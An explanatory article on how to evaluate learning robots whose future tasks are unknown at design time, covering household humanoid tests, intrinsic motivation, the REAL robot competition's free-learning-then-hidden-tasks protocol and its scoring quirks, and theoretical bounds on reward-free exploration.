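# How to evaluate agents whose eventual tasks are unknown at design time

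## Agents built before anyone knows their tasks

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. Engineers usually build an agent for a job they can describe in advance, such as sorting parcels, and evaluate it by having it do that job many times and counting the successes. But they intend some agents to keep learning after delivery and do whatever work their owners later think of. Engineers cannot test such an agent on all its eventual tasks while they are designing it, because they do not yet know what all those tasks will be.

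Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported that one San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can clean homes, where clutter and unpredictability made earlier automation fail. The maker of such a robot will never see most of the kitchens it works in. Drawers stick, families disagree about where the pans go, and someone will eventually ask for a task the designers didn't plan for.

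Gu and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this situation in *HomeBody*. They connected a Unitree G1 humanoid to GPT Astra, an OpenAI model that interprets images and text, put it in a kitchen it had never seen, and told it only that it was a kitchen robot and should explore. The robot recorded the room from viewpoints that Astra chose, and Astra built a three-dimensional model from the recordings. The robot then received requests, such as to gather the coffee bags on the island and throw out the spoiled milk and juice, or to fetch medicine that was out of sight in a drawer. Nobody had collected training data in that kitchen, but the designers had supplied a library of movements (navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, pick from a drawer). Astra could combine these in an order nobody had scripted, but the robot learned no new movements while carrying out the requests.

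Figure, a Californian robot maker, ran a larger test with Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoid. According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), the robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 unfamiliar homes and completed the entire task in 56% of trials. An otherwise identical system without pretraining on records of human activity did so in 8%. A Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and had its robots sit a housework exam in each"), gives 9% for that baseline and more detail on the rules. A living room counted as tidy only if all 13 to 15 toys were put away, and a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on all three chores with data from other places.

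That is still an ordinary benchmark, because the skill and the test are fixed and only the location changes. The robotics company Physical Intelligence acknowledged a similar limit in its model π0.5, which was meant to cope with new settings, not to accomplish new skills. Such results are impressive, and they are the right ones to collect for a robot with a settled list of chores. But if robots keep learning in the homes they go to, after a year one might have learned to descale kettles and another to sort the recycling. A bed-making score would measure neither skill, and since the two robots have practised different things, it is not obvious what test would compare them fairly.

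### Where the idea comes from

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "open-ended", as applied to intelligent machines, to a 1969 paper by A. V. Reader. Reader argued that the human intellect can master an unlimited range of tasks, so anyone who tried to prove a machine intelligent by comparing it with a human task by task would never finish.

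Developmental robotics, which models robot building on the mental growth of children and animals, made ignorance of the task a design principle. Its manifesto is *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, a short 2001 article in *Science* by Weng, McClelland and colleagues. The article describes the traditional approach, in which an engineer starts from a task, designs a way to represent it inside the machine, writes the program and runs it. It proposes starting from the body instead. The engineer designs the body for the conditions in which the robot will live, such as on land or under water, then writes one general developmental program and starts it at "birth". People then raise the robot by interacting with it. The program cannot be specific to a task because "the tasks are unknown at the time of programming", and the programmer does not know what future owners will want to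 teach.

A person pushed their modest prototype, SAIL, along the corridors of a large building, after which it could steer itself through similar corridors. A trainer encouraged or discouraged its behaviour with "good" and "bad" buttons.

Lecture slides from Michigan State University, where Weng worked, summarize the change in two formulas. In traditional engineering, *A* = *H*(*E*, *T*), meaning that a human *H* produces an agent *A* from the conditions *E* it will operate in and the task *T* it must do. In autonomous development, *A* = *H*(*E*). A thermostat does not qualify as autonomous development, and neither does a robot that does one job when the temperature is high and another when it is low, because in both cases the designer has built the task into the program. Although the design no longer depends on *T*, an evaluator still has to choose a task.

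### Rewards, policies and goals

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The agent's history, *h*, is everything it has observed and done so far. A reward function *R*(*h*) defines success by assigning a number to that history. For example, the reward could be 1 when the last cup is in the cupboard and 0 until then. A policy is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next action.

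A robot with one reward function and one policy has one job. A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired outcome *g* as an extra input, so the same robot can either put the cups away or lay the table. The reward function must also take the goal as an input, *R*(*h*, *g*), because having every cup in the cupboard is a success if the goal is to put the cups away but a failure if the goal is to lay the table.

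As Sigaud and colleagues observe, designers who cannot anticipate an agent's tasks cannot supply reward functions for them. The usual candidate for driving learning in the meantime is intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that the agent computes from novelty, surprise or growing competence rather than from success at an assigned task. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, distinguishes novelty, surprise and competence by what the agent has to measure.

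A robot needs only a memory to measure novelty. It compares what it perceives with what it has stored, and an unfamiliar jar attracts it until the jar becomes familiar. To measure surprise, the robot predicts what will happen when it flips a switch, compares the prediction with the result, and uses the size of the error as its reward. Where outcomes are random, the error never fades, so the robot could stand in front of a flickering light indefinitely. Rewarding improvement in prediction solves this problem, but the signal is noisy and adjusts slowly. Competence takes longest to measure because the robot must attempt a goal, often over many steps, and check how well it did. It can then focus its practice on the skills that are improving.

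Competence signals require goals, and an agent without assigned tasks has to find its own. Researchers call such an agent autotelic. It typically chooses goals from outcomes it has already brought about, and it learns fastest when those goals are near the limit of its abilities. For example, a robot that once opened a drawer by accident can adopt "drawer open" as a goal, practise it, and so discover what is inside. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent teachable if people can steer its choice of goals with demonstrations, instructions or feedback. They expect open-ended learning to be easier for a teachable agent than for one left entirely to itself.

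Achieving a user's goal is useful immediately, but a skill the robot learns beforehand, such as opening drawers, is useful only once somebody needs it. Baldassarre points out that this delay makes an intrinsic motivation hard to evaluate, and describes a remedy that the REAL robot competition adopted. The robot first explores freely in an intrinsic phase, with no tasks or rewards, and is then tested in an extrinsic phase. The split is somewhat artificial, because a working robot may well learn to handle an object while doing a job for its user.

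### Open-ended learning and its neighbours

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps acquiring new skills and knowledge without a fixed, assigned set of tasks. Authors often use the phrase interchangeably with three others, which matters for testing because each calls for a different measurement. Curriculum learning concerns the order in which an agent meets tasks, so that each prepares it for the next. Lifelong learning usually concerns forgetting, which evaluators test by returning the agent to old tasks after it has learned new ones. Continual learning, in a 2023 definition by Abel and colleagues, concerns settings in which the best agents never settle on a single policy. But in a kitchen that switches every month between the same two layouts, a robot that forgets each layout as it learns the other will keep changing forever without learning anything new. Sigaud and colleagues raise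 this objection in general form, which is why they wanted a separate definition of open-ended learning.

Their definition rests on one property. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for every time *t*, there is a later time *t′* at which it produces an item, such as a goal or behaviour, that is new from that observer's point of view. The number of distinct items must therefore grow without limit. An open-ended goal-conditioned agent is one whose goals come from such a process. The definition is deliberately minimal. Counting to ever higher numbers satisfies it for an undemanding observer, and, as they concede, it does not require the agent to get better at anything. No finite test can confirm that a process is open-ended, so they suggest plotting how many new goals an agent finds over its life and extrapolating. A curve that flattens towards a constant is evidence against open-endedness,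 while one that keeps climbing, even logarithmically, is evidence for it. This is practical, but somebody still has to decide which goals are new, and the extrapolation is only as reliable as the stretch of curve it is based on.

### Unknown to whom?

People describe an agent's tasks as "unknown" without saying whether they are unknown to the agent, the developer or the evaluator. How useful a test result is depends on which of these is meant.

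In Huh and colleagues' kitchen experiment, the robot explored before it was given any information about cartons or medicine, so it could not tailor its exploration to them. That limit did not apply to its designers, who had chosen its skills, including opening drawers. An evaluator can withhold the tasks from the agent until learning is over, which is easy to enforce when the agent learns from scratch in a simulator.

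Checking that a task is new is much harder when the agent has been trained on a large body of data. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), engineers asked a robot running a later model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. On its own, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts, and it did much better with step-by-step verbal coaching. After a long search for how it knew what an air fryer was, the engineers found two episodes in which a robot closed one, along with related recordings in a public dataset, and they think general material from the web probably helped too. The task was therefore only partly new to the robot. Figure's test leaves a similar gap. 华尔街见闻 reports that an AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects were absent from the data for the three chores, but the check it describes does not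 cover the far larger body of data on human activity used in pretraining.

The developer's ignorance also matters because a developer who knows the test can build the answer into the agent, perhaps without meaning to, through the choice of sensors, skills or practice rooms. The programmer Weng and colleagues had in mind doesn't know the tasks because the owners come later. An evaluator can create the same ignorance by inventing the tasks in secret or writing them after the design is frozen. But once developers have seen the tasks, or have submitted enough versions to learn from the scores, the next round is a weaker test.

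No test can reproduce the evaluator's own ignorance of an agent's future tasks. A random draw can hide which task will come up, but whoever wrote the generator has already fixed the task distribution, meaning the set of possible test tasks and the probability of each. Asking strangers to invent tasks widens the range, but only to what those strangers happen to think of. The two-phase design also treats the sampled tasks as representative of everything the environment might demand. That may be roughly true in a simulator with a table and a few objects. For a family kitchen over ten years, there is no full set of tasks to sample from, so any verdict about the robot there goes beyond what the test covered.

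### What a success rate leaves out

Capability is whether an agent can do its task. The owner of a kitchen robot also cares about which goals it pursues when its instructions don't cover a situation, what it damages while doing the task, and whether it stays within the limits it was given. A high success rate does not establish any of these alignment-relevant properties.

Two robots told to throw away the spoiled milk can get the same score while pursuing different goals. One checks the dates, and the other bins every carton it finds. If all the milk in the kitchen has spoiled, both get full marks because the test measures only what ends up in the bin. More trials of the same kind would not tell them apart. The evaluator has to think beforehand to include a good carton. The score can also miss damage. If the reward function counts cartons but not broken glasses, a robot that cracks a glass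 on every trip loses no points.

Testing whether an agent respects limits is harder still, because an agent that can't break a rule looks the same as one that obeys it. A robot that cannot open drawers will never break a rule against opening the medicine drawer. That may be good enough if the robot's skills are fixed. But if it keeps learning, its clean record stops being evidence once it can open drawers, and no earlier capability test could have shown what it would do then.

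An evaluator can include some of this in the score, as Figure did by counting any trial in which a human had to step in for safety as a failure. This rule makes the 56% more trustworthy, but the failure rate alone does not distinguish a toy left on the carpet from a robot that someone had to stop. The rule also relies on someone being there to recognise the danger, which is harder to guarantee when nobody foresaw the task.

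Free exploration can also be dangerous. A novelty signal can reward an agent at least as much for smashing a jar as for opening it, and can also reward it for turning on a gas tap. Baldassarre notes that when designers add novelty bonuses to help an agent find a user's reward, the bonuses fade with familiarity and so tend not to affect the final policy. This offers some reassurance about the finished robot's behavior, but not about the damage it might do while exploring.

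## Free learning followed by unannounced tasks: the REAL robot competition

REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) is the competition that Baldassarre, one of its organizers, described as a way to evaluate intrinsic motivations. It began under GOAL-Robots, an EU-funded research project, and ran three times between 2019 and 2022. Its two phases, free learning and then unannounced tasks, imitate human life, in which curiosity drives much of what a child learns and the adult later uses that learning for other ends.

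### Twenty hours at a table

*REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) sets out the protocol in full. It uses a simple simulation as a stand-in for a kitchen. An industrial arm with seven joints and a gripper faces a table with a shelf, which hold one to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. A fixed overhead camera supplies images of 320 by 240 pixels. The robot also senses its joint angles and anything that touches the gripper.

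The intrinsic phase lasts 15 million steps of 5 milliseconds each, or about 20.8 simulated hours. The robot starts with no motor skills and no trained network for recognizing objects. It has no built-in information that the red patch in its camera image is an object it could push. Nobody resets the scene, so objects stay where the arm leaves them unless they fall off the table, in which case the simulator returns them.

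The extrinsic phase consists of 50 tasks. In each one, the robot sees an image of the objects in their goal positions, the simulator moves the objects, and the robot has 10,000 steps, or 50 seconds, to recreate the image. It can keep learning during the test, but 50 seconds is only 1/1,500 of the time it has already spent learning.

The goals belong to three classes. In a 2D goal, all the objects stand on the table, well apart and in a fixed orientation. A 2.5D goal also uses the shelf, so the robot may have to lift an object onto it or bring one down. In a 3D goal, objects can lie at any angle and any distance apart. Of the 50 goals in the REAL-X experiments, 25 were 2D, 15 were 2.5D and 10 were 3D.

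The full version is so hard that the organizers also allowed simplified tracks. In these, the robot may receive the objects' coordinates instead of raw images, or work with a single object. It may also use a ready-made push called a macro-action, in which the arm lowers its closed gripper almost to the table, sweeps along a straight line and returns to an upright position out of the camera's view. The robot chooses only four numbers, the coordinates of the sweep's two ends. Without the macro-action, it must set every joint angle itself, and random joint movements rarely touch anything.

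### What the score rewards

Let *θ* stand for everything the robot has learned, stored as a list of parameters. Its goal-conditioned policy *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*, *θ*) gives the probability of action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*. Cartoni and colleagues define the aim of the intrinsic phase as finding the *θ* that maximizes

E[*R*(*g*)], with *g* drawn from *τ* and actions drawn from *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*, *θ*).

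Here *τ* is the task distribution and *R*(*g*) is the total reward for goal *g*. This is the usual objective of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, except that the robot must fix *θ* before seeing any goals. Because E is an average, a robot can fail every shelf goal and still score fairly well. Guaranteeing performance for every possible reward requires a different theory.

The score for one goal adds up a term for each of the *n* objects:

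*M*(*g*) = exp(−*c* *d*₁) + … + exp(−*c* *d*ₙ)

where each *d* is the distance between an object's final position and its goal position. The organizers chose *c* so that a miss of 10 cm earns 0.25. This makes *c* equal to ln 4 / 10, or about 0.139 per centimetre, and the score therefore halves with every 5 cm. An object exactly on target earns 1. At 5 cm it earns 0.5, at 10 cm 0.25 and at 20 cm 0.0625. Three perfectly placed objects earn 3, and the final score is the average over all 50 goals. Orientation does not count. Cartoni and colleagues left it out for simplicity, reasoning that a robot with good control of orientation will place objects more accurately anyway.

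The curve is steep near the target and almost flat far from it. Moving an object the last 5 cm to its target gains half a point, while moving it from 25 cm away to 20 cm gains about 0.03. Two very different robots could average 0.25 on single-object goals: one that always leaves the object 10 cm from its target, and one that gets a quarter of the goals exactly right and sends the object far away in the rest.

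The formula also has no term for where the object started. If a can starts 5 cm from its target, a robot that does nothing scores 0.5, while one that deliberately pushes the can but leaves it 8 cm away scores 0.33.

### In 2019, doing nothing was hard to beat

The first edition ran for six months on AIcrowd, a machine-learning contest website. Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-2019*, counted 75 subscribers and six finalists, and described the competition as very hard. *Round 1 Completed*, an organizer's forum post on AIcrowd, lists 158 sign-ups. Few of the people who signed up submitted anything. The rules had reserved Round 2 for the top 20 teams, but fewer than 20 were on the leaderboard, so the organizers let everyone advance.

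Controllers that stood still got the best score in Round 1, 0.235. In many of the goals, the objects started so close to their targets that random pushing made things worse, and an agent that moved at random scored about 0.100. The organizer singled out two teams for scoring without either strategy. One of them reached 0.134 shortly after the deadline, better than random movement but well below standing still. A competitor suggested keeping the easier Round 1 rules for the rest of the contest because nobody could beat the "doing nothing" policy.

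One entry outscored an arm that never moved, by 0.007. The leaderboard in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* lists it first with 0.242, followed by three scores of 0.235 and one of 0.220. AIcrowd's *Submission #24427* links the 0.242 to an account named ec_ai, which belonged to the organizers and so could not win. The entry scored 0.348 on the 2D goals and 0.331 on the 2.5D goals, so the 3D goals must have pulled its total down. AIcrowd's *Submission #25101*, from the team CIIRC-Incognite, shows the same pattern with lower scores, at 0.295 on the 2D goals, 0.263 on the 2.5D goals and 0.193 overall.

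The 2019 ranking is therefore poor evidence of who built the best learner. A robot that had learned something and tried to use it could easily finish below one that had learned nothing. The evaluator could fix this by subtracting, for each goal, the score the scene would have received if left untouched, or by drawing only goals far from the starting positions.

### How REAL-X learns and plans

Cartoni and colleagues built REAL-X, a family of systems, for their own benchmark. They report that these were the first systems to score above chance on it. Each has an explorer, an abstractor and a planner.

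During the intrinsic phase, the explorer performs one action after another. Each action lasts 1,000 steps and begins and ends with the arm upright. After each one, the explorer stores a triplet (*s*, *a*, *s′*): the state of the table before the action, the action, and the state afterwards. The full phase yields 15,000 triplets. In the basic version, the explorer chooses actions at random, and only about one in six moves the object by more than a centimetre.

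During the test, the planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm, to look for a chain of up to ten stored actions that leads from the present state to the goal, with each action starting where the previous one ended. When it finds a chain, the robot carries out only the first action, then looks at the table again and makes a new plan, because a push rarely ends exactly where it did before.

Requiring exact matches between the end of one action and the start of the next would almost never work, since the object is hardly ever in precisely the same place twice. The abstractor therefore decides when two states are close enough to treat as the same. It takes all the changes that the robot's actions caused during exploration, sorts them from smallest to largest and picks 200 thresholds at regular intervals along the list. The planner starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until it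 finds a plan. If even the loosest threshold yields no plan, the robot gives up on the goal. The thresholds stay within this range because a robot has no use for distinctions finer than the smallest change it can make, and if it merged states further apart than its largest change, no action would seem to do anything.

Cartoni and colleagues tested whether the abstractor mattered by replacing it with fixed thresholds for the object's two table coordinates. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1 cm scored 0.040, 1 and 2 cm scored 0.141, 2 and 4 cm scored 0.212, and 4 and 8 cm scored 0.150. The automatic method scored 0.216 without anyone trying different settings against the test.

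When the robot sees only images, the abstractor removes the parts of the picture that never change, then trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. The planner uses these numbers instead of coordinates. For pairs of positions up to 20 cm apart, distances between the compressed images had a correlation of 0.90 with real distances.

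The last version adds an intrinsic motivation. After 500 random actions, a second network learns to predict whether a proposed action will change the scene. Before each further action, the explorer generates up to 1,000 candidates and performs the first one that the network predicts will have an effect. By the end, about half the actions hit the object instead of one in six.

The scores below are averages over 30 repetitions with one object, so the maximum is 1. A dash means the experiments produced no score for that combination.

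| System | Coordinates, ready-made push | Images, ready-made push | Images, joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions during the test | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| Best fixed threshold | 0.212 | – | – |
| Automatic thresholds | 0.216 | – | – |
| Automatic thresholds and image compression | – | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| The same with intrinsic motivation | – | 0.234 | 0.149 |

The best system scored 0.234, about eleven times as high as random pushing, so the systems clearly learned something. The result is more modest in centimetres. A robot that always left the object 10.5 cm from its target would get the same score, and because of the shape of the scoring curve, the true average distance was at least that large. The low score is partly due to the shelf, which the ready-made push cannot reach. The 25 table goals must have supplied most of the points, but even if they supplied all of them,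 their average was no higher than 0.47. Under joint control, the arm could reach the shelf and found ways to knock objects off it, but it found no way to put them there.

Performance was much worse with a second object. The image-based system with the ready-made push scored 0.095 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

Cartoni and colleagues report a random agent's score in every condition but never the score of an agent that stands still, the comparison that proved so awkward in 2019. The near match between their 0.234 and the 0.235 for standing still in 2019 is a coincidence, because the 2019 goals had three objects, each of which could earn points by staying put. Their numbers allow a crude estimate of what standing still would have scored. A random agent has time for ten pushes per task. If each has a one-in-six chance of moving the object, the agent will leave it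 alone in about 16% of tasks. If those untouched objects had earned more than 0.13 on average, they alone would have lifted the random agent above its score of 0.021. Standing still would therefore probably have scored 0.13 at most, and perhaps much less. The results with the ready-made push are well above this ceiling. Those with joint control, at 0.139 and 0.149, are only just above it, and a published baseline would have shown whether they beat standing still.

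### Objects that stay where they land

Most reinforcement learning experiments reset the scene after every attempt, so the agent can try a slightly different push on the same cube in the same place and see what difference it makes. REAL forbids these resets, and Cartoni and colleagues came to regard this rule as one of the hardest parts of the challenge.

Without resets, each push that moves an object changes the starting point for the next. The robot hits the cube, the cube slides 12 cm and turns, and the robot must now push from a situation it has never seen. This makes it hard to build on earlier experience, especially early in learning, when the robot most needs repetition. A second object multiplies the possible arrangements, and one object can knock into the other, which makes the effects of a push look less regular. Cartoni and colleagues offer both as possible reasons for the drop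 with two objects, but did not test which mattered more.

Perception and action also depend on each other. The robot needs to move an object to work out from pixels what it is, and needs to know where the object is to move it deliberately. Resetting the scene would at least keep either perception or action fixed for a while. Cartoni and colleagues often used resets while developing the parts of REAL-X but left those results out, because in a real kitchen someone would have to stand by and keep putting the can back. This is a good reason, but it means that methods with strong results elsewhere may not transfer to this benchmark. For example, they mention a method that picks goals of intermediate difficulty, which would otherwise be of interest but needs the scene to return to its initial state after each attempt.

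### The later editions

For 2020, the organizers lengthened the intrinsic phase from 10 million steps to 15 million. They also published a working baseline with the same design as REAL-X, and AIcrowd's *Welcome to the REAL Robots 2020 competition!* invited entrants to modify it. Round 1 allowed object coordinates and the ready-made push, and only two entrants from outside the organizing team reached the leaderboard. Round 2 removed both aids, as AIcrowd's *Round 2 starts on November 16th!* (2020) announced, but still let teams ignore the gripper or keep it at a fixed angle. The organizers also added a depth camera, because entrants had complained since 2019 that an overhead picture makes it hard to judge the height of the shelf.

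That December, the baseline was averaging 0.150 in Round 2, and the organizers challenged entrants to beat it. The schedule in *REAL2020* put the final evaluation in February 2021. The topics in AIcrowd's *REAL 2020* forum run until March 2021 and include no announcement of a winner.

*REAL 2021* (Baldassarre, Montella and colleagues, 2021) presented the competition's third edition, open from August 2021 to June 2022, as a standard benchmark for the field. The *REAL Competition* page from ICDL, an academic conference on development and learning, lists prizes for the top three teams but no scores.

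Nobody seems to have published a better result than REAL-X since. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and Baldassarre, 2023), the journal version, has four citations in Scopus, so probably hardly anyone has tried. The old scores don't show what robots can do now. A humanoid that tidies living rooms in unfamiliar homes could presumably put a mustard bottle on a shelf, but it relies on pretraining, which REAL's strict rules exclude.

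### Does the score measure what the robot learned?

Cartoni and colleagues claim that performance in the extrinsic phase is "an objective measure" of a system's capacity to acquire knowledge on its own. They argue that the robot has too little time to learn much during the test, so it must have learned whatever it can do there beforehand. The timings support the first point well, since all 50 tasks together last about 42 minutes, against almost 21 hours of free learning. But they overlook that the ability could also have come from the people who wrote the program.

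Although the goals are hidden from the robot, the entrants know the table, the objects, the three goal classes and the scoring formula. *NeurIPS 2019* acknowledges that a person with this knowledge could easily write a reward function that trains the robot to grasp objects and move them around. The organizers relied on rules rather than hiding the tasks from entrants. The main rule, which AIcrowd calls the Golden Rule, forbids training an agent with the scoring function of the extrinsic phase or a variant of it. Entrants also had to open their source code to inspection.

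What counts as a hint was surprisingly hard to define. On AIcrowd's forum, an organizer explained that teams could not reward the arm for moving closer to the cube, because this would give away that the cube matters. They could reward surprise, which would apply to any task, even though it would also bring the arm back to the cube after an accidental collision. Entrants could not use image-processing software to find the red cube, but the baseline used the same software to remove the background. Cropping the image to the table would have revealed where the activity took place, but the organizers allowed one particular crop because most of the image was blank.

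The strict version also barred teams from restricting the arm to the space above the table. An organizer explained on AIcrowd that part of the difficulty of open-ended learning is finding the tiny useful region in a large space of actions, and a restriction does part of that search for the robot. The organizers did consider letting teams limit the arm's speed, because collisions at full speed are hard to predict.

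These rulings are sensible, and they show how much knowledge of the tasks designers can build in without writing a reward function. Code inspection can catch a forbidden reward function, but it can't easily catch a designer who tries five architectures and keeps the one that suits tabletop pushing. The REAL-X results give a rough estimate of how much a hint can help. With intrinsic motivation, switching from joint control to the ready-made push raised the score by 0.085, although the push cannot reach the shelf. Adding intrinsic motivation, which the benchmark is meant to encourage, raised the score by 0.012 with the push and 0.010 with joint control. Judging by the standard errors that Cartoni and colleagues report, neither of these smaller gains is clearly distinguishable from chance.

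The curious explorer scored barely higher than the random one, even though in one run it collected 4,269 actions that moved the object by more than a centimetre, compared with 2,435. Cartoni and colleagues varied the length of the intrinsic phase to find out why. Most of the performance came from the first 2,000 actions, and the curve levelled off at about 8,000. They conclude that the planner needs different actions, such as more precise ones, and not just more of them. They may well be right, but then the score measures knowledge only to the extent that the planner can use it to reduce the distance to the goal. A robot that spent its last ten hours learning how a can rolls might gain nothing. For studying open-ended learning, the curve is more informative than the final score, and other evaluators could produce one by running the same test after intrinsic phases of several lengths.

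Computing time also limited enforcement. In the ordinary rounds, entrants ran the intrinsic phase on their own computers and submitted the result, so the official evaluation covered only the test. To check that a robot had learned by itself, the organizers had to run both phases from scratch, which they planned to do only for Round 2 in 2019 and for the ten finalists in 2020. According to AIcrowd's *intrinsic phase timeout*, the intrinsic phase in 2019 took two days and eight hours of computing for an agent that did nothing, and could take a week for one that stopped to train its networks.

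The robot is also tested at the table where it learned. Cartoni and colleagues argue convincingly that, with no guidance about the tasks, the robot can carry over only what it has learned about how this arm and these objects behave. If those changed as well, there would be little reason to expect free learning to help. The choice also fits their picture of a household robot that learns in the kitchen where it will work. But a good score then applies only to one table and at most three familiar objects, and a robot moved to another kitchen could need another twenty hours of practice.

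The score also ignores any damage the robot does during those hours, so penalizing harmful exploration would require a separate measurement. The simulator replaces any object that falls off the table. A robot that repeatedly knocked the mustard bottle onto the floor while exploring would get the same score as a careful one that had learned as much.

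## Exploring without rewards and then being given any reward

Theorists have studied a stricter version of REAL's two-phase test. After exploring, the agent must perform almost as well as possible on any task, not just well on average. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) set out this version in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* and worked out how much exploration it takes.

### One set of records for every reward

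The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the environment is in one of *S* states and the agent picks one of *A* actions. The current state and action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. After *H* steps, the episode ends and the environment resets. A reward function *r* assigns each state and action pair a number between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most *H*.

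The agent first explores for *K* episodes, recording states and actions but receiving no rewards. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function and must compute a policy from its records alone. Let *V*(*π*, *r*) be the total reward that policy *π* earns on average under *r*, and let *B*(*r*) be the best average that any policy could earn. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, write the requirement in a form equivalent to

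Probability[ for every *r*: *B*(*r*) − *V*(*π*ᵣ, *r*) ≤ *ε* ] ≥ 1 − *δ*

where *π*ᵣ is the policy the agent computes for *r*, *ε* is the shortfall the evaluator will tolerate, and *δ* is the tolerated chance that exploration goes badly. Because "for every *r*" stands inside the brackets, one set of records has to serve all rewards at once. Someone could study the records, find their weakest spot and design a reward to exploit it, and the agent would still fall short by no more than *ε*.

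Jin and colleagues' algorithm uses artificial rewards to explore. For each state and each step of the episode, it gives the agent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there as often as possible. The agent then repeatedly runs policies drawn at random from this collection and estimates a model of the environment by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. When it is given a reward function, the agent uses this model to compute a policy, for example by working backwards from the last step.

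The algorithm neglects states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there only once in a million episodes, that state can hardly change the average reward. Neglecting it is harmless only because every reward is between 0 and 1, so the theory does not cover accidents that are extremely rare and extremely harmful.

Good records also allow people to judge existing policies by standards they think of later. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who must assess a deployed system against several safety criteria after the data are collected. Ordinary operating logs may not be enough, since they show what the system normally does and not what happens in the states it avoids.

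### Why every reward costs more than one

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of episodes their algorithm needs is of order

*K* ≈ *S*²*A* · poly(*H*) / *ε*²

where poly(*H*) is a power of the episode length, *H*⁵ in their case. The expression leaves out constants, logarithms and a term that fades as *ε* gets smaller. Halving the tolerated shortfall quadruples the number of episodes. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than *S*²*A*. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, have since settled the power of *H* at 3 for environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step.

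An agent that knows its one reward from the start needs a number of samples that scales with *SA* rather than *S*²*A*. To see where the extra *S* comes from, imagine a panel of buttons. Each button lights one of 100 lamps at random, with slightly different probabilities. If the agent knows what each lamp is worth, it needs to estimate only one number per button, the average reward from pressing it. It will misjudge the probabilities of individual lamps, but most of these errors cancel out in the average.

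If the reward comes later, someone can assign 1 to exactly those lamps whose probability the robot has overestimated for one button, and 0 to the rest, so that the errors add up. The robot can prevent this only by learning all 100 probabilities for each button, which takes about 100 times as many presses. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses a similar construction, in which a state has many almost equally likely successors, and repeats it across the environment. There are *SA* combinations of state and action, and each requires about *S* times as much data.

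### Fifty tasks in a sealed envelope

The agent needs far fewer episodes if the later tasks come from a finite list. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider *N* tasks that the agent never sees while exploring. Their algorithm sets all rewards to zero and adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps going to neglected parts of the environment. It needs on the order of *SA* · log *N* episodes, again multiplied by a power of *H* and divided by *ε*².

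The amount of data needed depends only weakly on *N* because the chance of a misleading estimate shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. To be right about all *N* tasks at once, the agent must make the chance of error on each task about *N* times smaller, which takes only about log *N* times as much data.

The table compares the amounts of data needed in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. The figures leave out *H*, *ε* and all constants, and use the natural logarithm.

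| What the agent must be ready for | Order of cost | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known while exploring | *SA* | 400 |
| 50 tasks fixed in advance | *SA* · log *N* | about 1,600 |
| Every possible reward | *S*²*A* | 40,000 |

These figures are relative, and multiplying each by *H*³/*ε*² gives the approximate number of episodes. If an episode lasts 10 steps and the evaluator tolerates a shortfall of 0.2 out of a possible 10, that factor is 25,000, and preparing for every reward takes on the order of a billion episodes. This is a worst case, and an environment with more regular structure may need far fewer.

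Going from 50 tasks to 2,500 only doubles the exploration needed. The list would need about 10⁴³ tasks before preparing for it took as much exploration as preparing for every possible task. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a lower bound of order *SA* · min(log *N*, *S*), which covers both cases.

Chen and Zhang's algorithm may look at the list of rewards while it explores, yet it still needs data of order *SA* · log *N*. Seeing the tasks beforehand saves little data, mainly an extra term that matters when the required accuracy is low. So an evaluator who writes 50 tasks and hides them until exploration ends does not make exploration much harder for the agent. Exploration takes much more data when the agent must prepare for a wider range of possible tasks. An agent could explore enough to do well on all 50 hidden tasks with about one twenty-fifth of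 the data it would need for every possible reward. The evaluator must also write the tasks without looking at the agent's records, because the smaller bound does not cover tasks aimed at gaps in them.

These results rest on several assumptions that a robot in a kitchen would not meet. The environment restarts after each episode, which REAL forbids. The agent sees the complete state, so "any reward" means any reward that depends only on what the state includes. If the state leaves out limescale, exploration cannot prepare the robot to descale a kettle. The agent also receives the reward as a formula, or at least its values for the steps it has recorded. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that when the reward is a user's direct feedback, the agent can discover the reward only by acting, so it must explore again.

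### When there are too many states to count

Even a small camera image has more possible values than a robot could see in its lifetime, so a bound that grows with *S*² is useless for a robot that works from images. The usual remedy is to describe each state and action by a list of *d* features and generalize between those with similar features.

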